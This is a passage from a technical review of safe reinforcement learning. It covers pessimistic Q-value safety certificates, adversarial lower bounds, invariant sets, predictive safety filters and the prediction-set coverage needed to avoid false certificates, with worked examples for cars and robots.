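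In *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of worst case. Their method, HAMBO, uses recorded data to find a lower bound on a given policy's return. They tested it on a simulated pendulum, a hopping robot and a running robot, with five random seeds. Both versions stayed below the true return in every case. The fixed-model bound was always closer, and they recommend it over the per-step version. These results are encouraging for estimates of average return, but we can learn little about rare failures from five seeds on three tasks, and a single combination like the ice and the gravel is enough to produce a false certificate.

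### Noisy dynamics

If the same action can have different results, a set that must contain every possible next state may become uselessly large. With Gaussian noise, for example, no state is strictly impossible. The usual solution is to replace the set of states with a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of probability distributions over next states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the resulting operator for state values. Written for Q-values, with a minimum over distributions, it becomes

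$$\underline{\mathcal B}Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The calculation now averages over the possible next states under each distribution in the set, then takes the lowest average because the agent doesn't know which distribution is true. Averaging preserves order and cannot enlarge the difference between two guesses, so the operator is still a monotone contraction. Coverage now means that the set contains the true distribution. The Bellmin operator is the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one state.

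The averages change what a high value proves. In the driving example, suppose the set for driving fast contains two distributions, one with no risk of a skid and one with a 10% risk. The worst-case value $q$ of driving fast then satisfies

$$q = 1 + 0.5\,\big(0.9\,q + 0.1 \times (-4)\big),$$

so $q \approx 1.45$. This clears the threshold of 0 comfortably, even though one step in ten may lead to a crash. With random outcomes, a value above the threshold no longer rules out an unsafe result, and the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and choose the penalty and threshold to match.

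### The cost of an exact calculation

When the states fit in a table, applying the Bellmin operator takes little computation. With 10,000 states, three actions and five predictions for each state-action pair, one update involves 150,000 predictions. But a robot with ten state variables, each divided into ten intervals, has ten billion states. For systems this large, a program can instead search forwards from the current state.

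Thomas and colleagues look ten steps ahead in their experiments. For a single sequence of actions, an exact search with five models has five possible states after one step, 25 after two and $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, after ten. If the agent can choose among three actions at every step, the tree has $15^{10}$ branches, or about 577 billion. The fixed-model calculation needs only five simulations per action sequence, which partly explains its appeal.

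The tree also has to end somewhere, and the program needs a lower bound on the value of each final state. Each branch needs to end in a state that the agent already knows to be recoverable, such as a car at a standstill away from traffic. If the program assumed a crash at the end of every branch instead, no action would ever pass. With a failure horizon of ten steps, for example, the penalty is large enough to put ten perfect steps followed by a crash below the threshold.

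Approximating the Q-values with a neural network avoids building the tree, but the lower-bound proof covers only exact updates. Training fits the network to many states at once, and the resulting errors can make some values higher than the exact ones.

### Adversaries inside confidence regions

HAMBO also has a version for infinitely many possible next states. Its model supplies a predicted mean $\mu(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ for each state variable. An imaginary opponent, the adversary, then picks the next state within these limits:

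$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\eta(s,a)\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the region, and $\eta$ has one component for each state variable. Noise can be added to $s'$ afterwards. Choosing $\eta$ to make the return as low as possible is itself a control problem, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) had already used this construction to train agents that withstand disturbances.

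Rothfuss and colleagues prove that if the regions contain the true dynamics everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, the lowest return that any adversary can achieve is a lower bound on the given policy's true return with at least the same probability. The pessimistic Q-value, in contrast, is computed assuming the best response to each predicted state. The bound for the given policy could still certify an action, because the best policy does at least as well. However, training may fail to find the strongest adversary, in which case the computed return is higher than the true minimum and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

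In a small test of HAMBO, a point moves across a plane from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$, and the circle of radius 1 around the origin is dangerous. The recorded data come from a policy that makes a wide detour through $(0, 1.6)$. The policy under test moves in straight lines through $(0, 1.1)$ and comes within 0.96 of the origin, just inside the circle. A simulation with the model's mean prediction stays outside the circle, so the policy wrongly appears safe. HAMBO correctly identifies the danger because its adversary pushes the simulated path into the circle while staying within the confidence regions.

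The bound can become very loose over long simulations. The guarantee that Rothfuss and colleagues derive for the gap between the bound and the true return contains the factor

$$T^2\big(1 + \bar L_f + (1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta\,\bar L_\sigma\big)^{T-1},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $d$ the number of state variables, and $\bar L_f$ and $\bar L_\sigma$ measure how sensitive the dynamics and the uncertainty are to small changes. Even with $\bar L_f = 1$ and $\bar L_\sigma = 0$, the factor is 51,200 for ten steps. The measured bounds loosened much more slowly than this, but on the pendulum both ensemble versions fell off the chart at 400 steps. One reason is that the adversary can steer a long simulation into regions without data, where the uncertainty leaves it even more freedom.

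### Subtracting an uncertainty penalty

Keeping a single prediction and adding an allowance for its error takes less computation than working with a set of next states. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) does this for problems with a separate safety cost and a limit on its expected discounted total. (This Ma is not the one who co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) At each step of a simulation, the method adds $\gamma\beta u(s,a)$ to the predicted cost. The term $u$ is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and $\beta$, unrelated to HAMBO's $\beta$, limits how much later costs can change with that distance. The allowances add up to cover the total effect of the model's errors, so a policy that meets the limit with them included also meets it in reality. In terms of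 rewards, this means subtracting an uncertainty penalty at every step.

For finite problems, Ma and colleagues calculate $u$ from the number of times $n$ that the agent has tried an action in a state:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, but it requires a lot of data. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent needs about 13,000 trials of every action in every state to bring $u$ down to 0.1. Even that much data may not help. If costs range from 0 to 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total cost is at most 100. Without further knowledge of the system, $\beta$ is also 100, and the allowances add up to 990, nearly ten times the largest possible cost.

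Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so conservative that no policy meets the limit. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt n$ for finite problems and $\kappa$ times a measure of the model's uncertainty for continuous ones. After each episode, they raise $\kappa$ if the real cost exceeded the limit and lower it if the cost stayed below. In small gridworlds, this adaptive method completed training without a violation. But the proof does not cover a penalty tuned this way, and if $\kappa$ starts too small, the agent has to exceed the limit before the method raises it.

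An uncertainty penalty based only on the spread of predictions also subtracts the same amount whether the uncertainty is harmless or dangerous. If a car may stop either 5 or 7 metres short of a pedestrian, both predictions are safe, and the Bellmin operator uses the lower of two acceptable values. If the car may stop either 1 metre short or 1 metre too far, the spread is the same, but one prediction is a collision. A penalty large enough for the second case is far too large for the first, and makes the agent reject an action that is safe under every prediction in the set.

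## The threshold test and what it proves

Theorem 3.1 of Thomas and colleagues combines the penalty with the lower bound that the Bellmin operator gives. It assumes coverage for every state and action, rapid failure and a large enough penalty. Under these conditions, if at least one action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$\underline Q^*(s,a) \ge \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

then the greedy action in $s$, the one with the highest pessimistic Q-value, is safe.

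The proof is short. For any unsafe action $a'$,

$$\underline Q^*(s,a') \;\le\; \tilde Q^*(s,a') \;<\; \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality is the lower bound, which follows from coverage. The second follows from the penalty, provided that its exponent is the corrected $H^*+1$. Every action whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold is therefore safe. If any action reaches it, the greedy action does too, because it has the highest pessimistic value.

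This argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. Every certified action is safe, so the agent doesn't have to take the greedy one. It could pick the certified action that reveals most about the system, or the one that is most comfortable for the passengers.

### Sets that the agent can stay inside

The theorem is of little use if no action passes the test. Control theory gives a condition under which at least one always does. Suppose a set of states $K$ contains no violations and, in every state of $K$, some action keeps the whole predicted set inside $K$. Then $K$ is a robust controlled invariant set. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) gives almost the same definition, with a bounded disturbance in place of the predicted set. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes it as a set in which some policy can keep the system despite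 all possible model errors and noise.

Suppose the car's brakes may slow it by anywhere from 4 to 8 metres per second every second, depending on how wet the road is. At speed $v$ it needs at most $v^2/8$ metres to stop. The states in which the pedestrian is further away than that form a set $K$, because braking keeps the car inside it however wet the road is. At 20 metres per second, the pedestrian must be more than 50 metres away for the state to be in $K$, so the state with 30 metres left is outside it.

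To see that every state in $K$ passes the test, let $v_K$ be the lowest pessimistic value that the best action has anywhere in $K$. In each state of $K$, the action that keeps the predicted set inside $K$ earns at least $r_{\min}$ and leads, at worst, to a state worth $v_K$. Hence

$$v_K \ge r_{\min} + \gamma v_K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_K \ge \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The action that keeps the predicted set inside $K$ has a value of at least $r_{\min} + \gamma v_K$, so it passes too. The proof uses neither coverage nor the size of the penalty, so if a model with wrong predictions has such a set, the states in that set also pass. Without coverage, passing does not show that an action is safe under the true dynamics.

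The test needs a small predicted set for only one action in each state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a simulated car whose steering command may be reversed at any moment. Steering right may send the car right or left, but driving straight has only one possible result, because reversing a command of zero changes nothing. On an open plane with one obstacle, the states from which a straight path misses the obstacle form a set $K$, however unpredictable the steering is. Seo and Bajcsy also show that a poor model can make this robust action appear dangerous by including an impossible swerve into the obstacle in the predicted set for driving straight.

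Smaller predicted sets allow a larger $K$. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) defines the safe set as the largest robust controlled invariant set within the constraints, and notes that a tighter bound on the unknown part of the dynamics makes it less conservative. But the bound must still be wide enough to contain the real dynamics. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) tests the effect of uncertainty on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position, a velocity and a limited control input. The learned invariant sets matched the known exact sets well, and adding disturbances made the set visibly smaller.

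### Constant rewards

If every action outside a violation earns the same reward $r_0$, the converse also holds, and the certified states are exactly the largest possible $K$. The threshold is then $r_0/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the highest return that any trajectory can earn. Suppose an action passes the test, and let $m$ be the value of the worst state in its predicted set. Then

$$r_0 + \gamma m \ge \frac{r_0}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{r_0}{1-\gamma}.$$

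Even the worst predicted state therefore has an action whose Q-value reaches the threshold. No certified state is a violation, and a certified action keeps every predicted next state within the certified states, so these states form a robust controlled invariant set. It is the largest such set because every state in any other one also passes the test.

Massiani and colleagues cover the version of the threshold test for known dynamics. In their zero-reward case, only recoverable states have the value 0. They expect their results to extend to systems with disturbances, where the largest robust set would replace the set of recoverable states.

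### One action at a time

When rewards vary, a certified action can lead to a state in which nothing passes. Suppose the action earns $r$. From the same calculation, the worst state in its predicted set has a value of at least

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} - r\right) = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r-r_{\min}}{\gamma}.$$

The next state may therefore fall short of the threshold by up to $(r-r_{\min})/\gamma$. This shortfall is zero if the action earns only $r_{\min}$, so every state it can lead to is certified. A higher reward can help an action pass, even though the agent has already collected that reward by the time it reaches the next state.

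In the following example, which is not from the literature, this can end in a violation even though every condition of the theorem holds. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let rewards range from 0 to 1, so the threshold is 0. From state $x$, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or go, which leads to an irrecoverable state $y$. The failure horizon is one step, so the corrected bound requires $C > 0.235$. With $C = 0.25$, a violation has a value of $-2.5$.

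| State | Action | Reward | True next state | Predicted set | Pessimistic Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | advance | 1 | $x$ | {$x$} | 0.8875 |
| $x$ | wait | 0 | $x$ | {$x$, violation} | −2.25 |
| $x$ | go | 1 | $y$ | {$y$} | −0.125 |
| $y$ | any | 1 | violation | {violation} | −1.25 |

Advancing from $s$ passes the test, and it is safe because the agent could wait in $x$ forever. But under the model's predictions, waiting could cause a violation. In $x$, neither action passes, and the greedy policy chooses to go because $-0.125$ is higher than $-2.25$. Two steps later, the agent reaches a violation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to states with a certified action.

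Advancing passes the test even though, in the worst case, every plan from $s$ ends in a violation. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most two rewards before the violation, and the penalty is large enough to outweigh them. The worst case from $s$ includes three rewards, which would be impossible if the step to $x$ were unsafe, so $x$ must be recoverable. The certificate for $s$ thus proves that a safe action exists in $x$ without identifying it. A certificate based on a set $K$ also provides a plan, because every state in $K$ has an action that keeps the agent in $K$.

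Massiani and colleagues found a related problem even with known dynamics. On their simulated satellite, they used a reward that was never positive and penalised high speed and thrust. The states with a value of at least 0 then made up only part of the recoverable set. They warn that it may be impossible to keep the system inside such a subset.

A pessimistic value well above the threshold does give the agent more time. If a certified action exceeds the threshold by $e$ and earns $r$, the best action in the next state exceeds it by at least

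$$\frac{e-(r-r_{\min})}{\gamma}.$$

For the step from $s$ to $x$, this gives $(0.8875-1)/0.9 = -0.125$, exactly the value in the table. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards from 0 to 1 and a margin of 50, half the maximum, the greedy policy is sure to find a certified action in each of the next 68 states. An agent that tracks this margin gets some warning before it reaches a state with no certified action.

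### Certificates that last

The agent therefore has to at least repeat the test in every state. In the example, this would reveal the problem in $x$, but by then both available actions fail. It would be better to refuse the step from $s$.

A slightly stricter test guarantees that every predicted next state has a certified action. It requires an action's pessimistic value to be at least $r + \gamma r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Advancing fails this test because its pessimistic value is 0.8875 and the threshold is 1. However, passing the test guarantees only two safe actions in a row. If we add a state before $s$ with an action that leads to $s$, that action can pass the stricter test even though no action in $s$ passes it.

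The designer can remove the limit on the number of steps by computing the certificate with a safety-only reward, which keeps the penalty and sets all task rewards to 0. Waiting in $x$ is still worth $-2.25$, and going is now worth $0.81 \times (-2.5) = -2.025$. Advancing from $s$ is worth about $-1.82$, so the program refuses it. In return, an agent that starts in a certified state and takes only certified actions always reaches another certified state, as long as the predicted sets contain the true next states. Among the certified actions, it can choose the one with the highest task value.

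This guarantee depends only on the set $K$, so it is more conservative. The step from $s$ to $x$ is safe, and the original test proves this using $H^*$, which the safety-only test doesn't use. If a trustworthy $H^*$ is available and the agent has some other way to stay safe in $x$, refusing the step may be an unnecessary loss.

Starting the updates from the lowest possible value no longer works well here, because the values of the states in $K$ then rise towards the threshold of 0 but never quite reach it. When the states fit in a table, the program can avoid this problem by computing $K$ directly:

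1. Start with all states that are not violations.
2. Remove every state in which no action keeps the whole predicted set among the remaining states.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

In the example, the procedure removes $y$, then $x$, then $s$, so $K$ is empty. With $n$ states, it needs at most $n$ rounds plus a final check. The reachability methods described earlier also work backwards from the violations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods typically approximate the safe set closely, but that the computation needed on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

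### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing $K$ by planning from the current state. It sits between a learning algorithm and the system and changes proposed actions as little as possible. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) certify an action only if the system will stay within its limits at all later times, with a chosen probability, when the action is applied and the filter intervenes from then on. This guarantee is much stronger than that of Theorem 3.1.

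At each step, the filter searches for a plan of $N$ actions that stays within the limits and ends in a terminal safe set, for which the designer already has a controller that keeps the system safe. This set is typically the region around a stable resting position. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the proposed action. If the filter finds a plan, it applies the first action and keeps the rest.

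At the next step, the filter may fail to find a new plan of $N$ actions. The remaining $N-1$ actions of the old plan still lead to the terminal set, so it searches for a plan of that shorter length, which must exist. If it keeps failing to find a full-length plan, it shortens the horizon at each step until the system reaches the terminal set and the designer's controller takes over. So the agent never arrives in a state like $x$ without a safe action to take. If the filter had been running in $s$, it would have approved the first step only with a complete plan for what comes after $x$.

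With an inexact model, the real system drifts away from the planned states. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that a feedback controller can shrink small deviations, and they tighten the limits more for each later step of the plan. The fraction by which the limits shrink $i$ steps ahead is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is chosen by the designer and $\rho$, less than 1, describes how quickly feedback corrects deviations. Their pendulum example uses $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, so after 20 steps the limits have shrunk by about 38%. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the estimated model error is small. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every $\epsilon > 0$, some positive error bound is small enough to make the method work. If the filter finds a plan at the start, the system then stays within its limits forever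 with the chosen probability. The error estimates must hold at all times, which is a form of coverage.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) shows that this is closely related to the set $K$. If the terminal set is invariant, the states from which the filter can find a plan form a robust invariant set. A new full-length plan then exists at every step, a property called recursive feasibility, so the filter no longer needs the old plan. In effect, the filter extends a small known safe set to a larger one without listing the larger set's states.

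The filter is more limited than a safety-only certificate in two ways. It can approve only states from which the system can reach the terminal set within $N$ steps, whereas $K$ has no time limit, and it requires the designer to know a terminal set in advance. The original threshold test doesn't need a terminal set, because it uses the failure horizon to draw conclusions about what happens beyond the prediction. Thomas and colleagues can therefore describe their theorem as a way to establish safety from short-horizon predictions, but for the same reason their certificate may not include a plan.

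### After a refusal

With exact calculations and a safety-only reward, an agent that starts in $K$ and takes only certified actions never encounters a refusal if coverage holds and the model stays the same. A refusal can still occur if the agent starts outside $K$, a disturbance pushes it out, or retraining enlarges some predicted sets. Retraining alone doesn't invalidate the old certificates. If the old sets contained the true next states, the old plan still works, so the agent should keep it until it has a new one.

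The agent therefore needs a backup plan before it has to use one. A simple method is to choose a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and approve an action only if this policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes such a filter for known dynamics, which approves an action if the next state is in the backup policy's recoverable set and otherwise applies the backup policy. Checking one policy takes much less computation than searching for the best plan, but the filter rejects an action if only a different policy could keep the system safe afterwards.

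Designers can also vary when the backup takes over. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) builds on a method called gatekeeper, which simulates switching at different times and follows the ordinary policy until the latest safe switching time. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), the backup controller returns the system to the safe set within $N$ steps for every disturbance in the assumed range. The same controller can then be used again, so the guarantee continues to hold.

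A safety filter that falls back on an earlier plan stops protecting the system once that plan runs out. The filter in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reuses its previous plan when it fails to find a new one. The paper proves safety by induction, assuming that the predictions contain the real trajectory and that the terminal set is safe. In practice, however, the researchers estimate the terminal set from states where the filter found plans before. The search for a new plan failed in at most 2% of time steps on most tasks, but in the worst case, on a two-jointed arm, it failed in about 39%. After $N$ failures in a row, the program replaces the hard limits with large penalties. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a mechanism that brings the system back within its limits after a disturbance pushes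 it past them.

Another response to a refusal is to choose the action that seems least harmful. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter to do this when no action meets its learned safety condition, which it describes as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. But this rule would fail in state $x$ if the agent ranked actions by their pessimistic values. Even with the safety-only reward, going scores $-2.025$ and waiting $-2.25$. The agent would go, choosing a certain violation in two steps over a possible violation in one, because discounting shrinks the penalty for the later violation.

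The predicted sets also give an upper bound on the true value, by the same monotonicity argument, if the Bellmin operator takes the best predicted state instead of the worst. A safe action's true value is at least the safety threshold, so an action whose upper bound is below the threshold must be unsafe. In $x$, with the original rewards, the upper bound for going is $-0.125$, so going is unsafe. The upper bound for waiting is 0, which doesn't determine whether waiting is safe.

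An agent that remembers its certificate from $s$ also knows that some action in $x$ is safe. Going is unsafe, so waiting must be safe. The agent can find the safe action by elimination, even though it has the lowest pessimistic value. This works only when one candidate is left. If $x$ had a second uncertain action, the agent would know that at least one of the two was safe but would have to guess which.

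## Which transitions the predicted sets must cover

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the predicted set contains the true next state for every state and every action. Finite data cannot establish this unless the agent knows something about the dynamics in advance. But to rule out a false certificate for one action, the proof only needs the sets to cover at most $H^*+1$ transitions.

### Why data alone cannot establish coverage

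Suppose none of an agent's million recorded transitions shows action $a$ in state $s$. Two systems can both match every record even if $a$ leads to a harmless state in one and to a violation in the other. A model that guarantees coverage in both systems must include both outcomes in its predicted set. Because one of them is a violation, the action fails the threshold test. Without further assumptions, the agent can certify only actions it has already tried in exactly the same state, which is of little use in a continuous state space.

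*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that even if the dynamics are linear and only two numbers are unknown, no first action is guaranteed to be safe for all values of those numbers. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore starts from a class of possible dynamics around an initial estimate. The class must contain the true dynamics, which provides coverage, and at least one policy must be safe under every member, so that the agent has a policy it can certify.

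Requiring only a high probability of coverage at each input doesn't remove the problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers methods that guarantee coverage with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at every input, for every possible data distribution. If inputs are continuous, such a method must include each possible outcome in the predicted set at every input with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the predicted set for gentle braking on an empty road would include a collision at least 99% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the same result in terms of width, showing that the prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost all such inputs.

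Useful sets therefore require either an assumption about the dynamics, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics change between neighbouring states, or a weaker guarantee, such as the average coverage that conformal prediction provides.

### Following an unsafe action to the violation

The following derivation, which is not in the 2021 paper, shows which transitions the predicted sets must cover. Let $\underline V(s)$ be the highest pessimistic Q-value in state $s$. Suppose the agent takes an unsafe action $a_0$ in state $s_0$ and then follows the greedy policy. The real system passes through states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and reaches its first violation at $s_n$. Because $a_0$ is unsafe, $n$ is at most $H^*+1$.

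If the first predicted set contains $s_1$, the worst state in that set is worth at most $\underline V(s_1)$. Hence

$$\underline Q^*(s_0,a_0) = r_0 + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s_0,a_0)} \underline V(s') \;\le\; r_0 + \gamma \underline V(s_1).$$

The agent picks the greedy action $a_1$ in $s_1$, so $\underline V(s_1) = \underline Q^*(s_1,a_1)$. If the set for this action contains $s_2$, the same step gives

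$$\underline Q^*(s_0,a_0) \;\le\; r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 \underline V(s_2).$$

After $n$ such steps, the path reaches the violation. Its value is $-C/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the model predicts elsewhere, because the calculation treats violations as absorbing. The result is

$$\underline Q^*(s_0,a_0) \;\le\; r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} - \frac{\gamma^n C}{1-\gamma} \;<\; \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

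The last inequality is the corrected penalty condition. An unsafe action can therefore pass the test only if at least one of the $n$ sets along this path does not contain the true next state.

Missing a single transition can be enough to certify an unsafe action. In the earlier three-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C = 0.25$, "go" has a pessimistic value of at most $-0.125$ and fails the test if the sets cover both transitions on the way to the violation. If the second set instead contains only the starting state, the agent can loop forever in the model and earn 1 at every step. "Go" then has a pessimistic value of 10, the highest possible, even though the first prediction is correct.

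Most of the state space doesn't matter for a given certificate. The predicted sets can be wrong for later actions that the greedy policy would not take and for states that it would not reach within $H^*$ steps. They can also be wrong for states that appear only in the model's predictions, since the derivation follows the real path. That path must be the greedy one, because another action in $s_1$ may have a pessimistic value below $\underline V(s_1)$, and a bound on that action does not limit $\underline V(s_1)$.

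The agent can't identify the real path in advance without knowing $T$, but the path stays inside the tree of predicted states as long as the sets cover it. Coverage throughout that tree is therefore sufficient. The tree is finite, unlike the full state space. With five predictions per set and $H^* = 10$, the tree for one action followed by the greedy policy contains about 12 million state-action pairs.

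### Misses that do no harm

Each step of the derivation uses a condition that is weaker than coverage:

$$\min_{s' \in \hat T(s_k,a_k)} \underline V(s') \;\le\; \underline V(s_{k+1}).$$

The predicted set only has to contain some state whose value is no higher than that of the true next state. Suppose a car will stop 3 metres short of a pedestrian, and the model predicts 1 or 2 metres. Both predictions are wrong, but if less room means a lower value, the lower bound still holds.

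Petrik and Russell (2019) use this condition in *Beyond Confidence Regions* for robust decision processes with random outcomes. The usual approach is to build a confidence region, a set that contains the true transition probabilities with high probability. This region gives a lower bound that is valid for all policies and value functions at once. Petrik and Russell point out that the bound only has to hold for the policy and value function that the program computes.

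The sets are hard to choose because the best ones depend on the value function, which itself depends on the sets. RSVF keeps a list of value functions, starting with one, and builds sets that give a valid bound for those on the list. It then solves the decision problem with these sets, adds the resulting value function to the list and repeats. It stops when the current sets also give a valid bound for the newest value function. This may never happen, in which case RSVF can fall back on ordinary confidence regions.

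They tested the method on a single action with five possible next states, using 200 simulated data sets and a target confidence of 95%. The bounds from confidence regions never exceeded the true value, although a 95% target permits this 5% of the time. RSVF's bounds were tighter and exceeded the true value about 5% of the time. On two complete decision problems, even RSVF's bounds never exceeded the true value, so its sets were still larger than necessary. In the single-action test, they drew the true system from the prior distribution that the method assumed, an advantage that a real application may not offer.

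Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller set for when the order of the states by value is known. By their formulas, with 100 states, four actions and an overall error probability of 5%, knowing the order reduces the number of samples needed for a set of radius 0.1 from about 15,700 to about 2,700 for each action in each state.

A certificate can also remain valid despite some harmful misses if the action clears the threshold by a margin. If the set at step $k$ overestimates the value of the true next state by $e_k$, the bound on $\underline Q^*(s_0,a_0)$ rises by $\gamma^{k+1}e_k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, eleven overestimates of 0.5 each add up to about 5.2, so a margin of that size is enough to offset them. A margin helps less when a set misses a violation, because the error then includes the entire penalty.

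### Sets that are too wide

Adding a state to a predicted set can lower a pessimistic Q-value but never raise it. Sets that are too wide can therefore cause refusals, as the possible skid does in the driving example, but not false certificates. Only a set that misses the true next state violates the theorem's assumption.

Widening every set reduces the risk of false certificates but causes more refusals. In the extreme case, every set contains every state, so coverage is perfect and no action passes. Thomas and colleagues expect nearly this outcome in regions far from the data.

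After a refusal, the agent can switch to a backup plan or collect more data. But it can't tell a false certificate from a valid one until it is in trouble, so a low refusal rate alone is not evidence of a good model.

### The probability of a false certificate

Suppose each set along the path misses the true next state with probability at most $\alpha$. The union bound states that the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. An unsafe action therefore passes the test with probability at most

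$$(H^*+1)\,\alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $H^* = 10$, the union bound is 11%. If the misses were independent, the probability of at least one would be 10.5%, so the bound is only slightly loose here. To lower the bound to 1% with the same $H^*$, each set may miss only about once in 1,100 cases. With $H^* = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

These figures apply to a single unsafe action. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions with $\alpha = 0.01$ will have up to ten misses on average among the transitions it experiences. Many may be harmless, but a low error rate per step is not enough to make a long run safe.

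### Planning towards the errors

The calculation also leaves unclear which actions $\alpha$ applies to. A training method might produce sets that miss the true next state in 1% of training runs for any state and action chosen in advance. But the greedy policy chooses its actions after training, using the same sets. If a set wrongly leaves out a crash, the action's value rises and the policy becomes more likely to choose it, so the miss rate for chosen actions can exceed 1%.

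Suppose all 20 actions in a state are unsafe, and each action's set independently misses the danger with probability 1%. The probability that at least one set misses it is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If such a miss makes an action look better than all the others, the greedy policy chooses it. The error rate for the chosen action is then about 18%, compared with 1% for an action picked at random.

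Looking several steps ahead makes this worse. With a failure horizon of two steps and 20 actions in each state, up to 421 transitions can follow an unsafe action before the violation. If each predicted set independently has a 1% chance of missing the true next state, the chance that at least one of 421 misses is 98.5%. If that set contains only a recoverable state and all the other predictions are exact, the program finds the route to that state and certifies the unsafe action. Real models tend to make similar errors for similar actions, so the misses are not independent and the chance of at least one may be much lower. Even so, the union bound of $(H^*+1)\alpha$ is valid only if $\alpha$ is the miss probability on the transitions that the greedy policy selects.

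*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) studies this problem for a single decision. Its "max–min" rule picks the action whose worst predicted outcome is best, as the greedy pessimistic policy does at each step. The paper shows that covering each action's outcome separately with probability $1-\alpha$ does not ensure that the chosen action's outcome is covered with that probability. The relevant property is "policy-coupled coverage", meaning that the set for the action the rule chooses contains the actual outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

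The method fits a model on one part of the data and fixes the decision rule on another. It then adjusts the size of the sets on a third part, using only cases in which the recorded action matches the one the rule would choose. In a simulation with three actions and four possible outcomes, this method reached its target coverage, while a method that skipped the adjustment did not. The guarantee is an average over situations, so coverage can still be poor in a rare but dangerous one.

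Similar selection errors occur outside control problems. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) selects hospital patients by optimising their predicted time in intensive care under a budget. Ordinary conformal intervals were overconfident for the selected patients, but intervals designed for the selection process had the correct coverage.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general reason for concern. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real system. On large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable for any model that does not rank all policies correctly. But this result doesn't rule out safety certificates. A certificate remains valid even if the pessimistic Q-values rank safe actions in the wrong order, provided that every unsafe action stays below the threshold.

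Restricting where the planner searches can limit the effect. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) stops simulated trajectories when they enter regions where the model is too uncertain. To produce a certificate, the program would still need a valid lower bound at each stopping point, as it does at the ends of a search tree.

A more thorough solution is to guarantee coverage for all transitions at once, whichever ones the policy selects. When the states fit in a table, Petrik and Russell's confidence regions do this by dividing the permitted error probability among all state-action pairs. With 100 states, four actions and a total error probability of 5%, each pair gets 0.0125%. A continuous system has infinitely many pairs, so this division is impossible unless the dynamics link the pairs.

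### Certifying a probability of safety

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume such a link. In a linear Markov decision process, a known function $\phi$ describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features. The probability that the next state falls in a region $B$ is a weighted sum of these features:

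$$\Pr(s' \in B \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(B).$$

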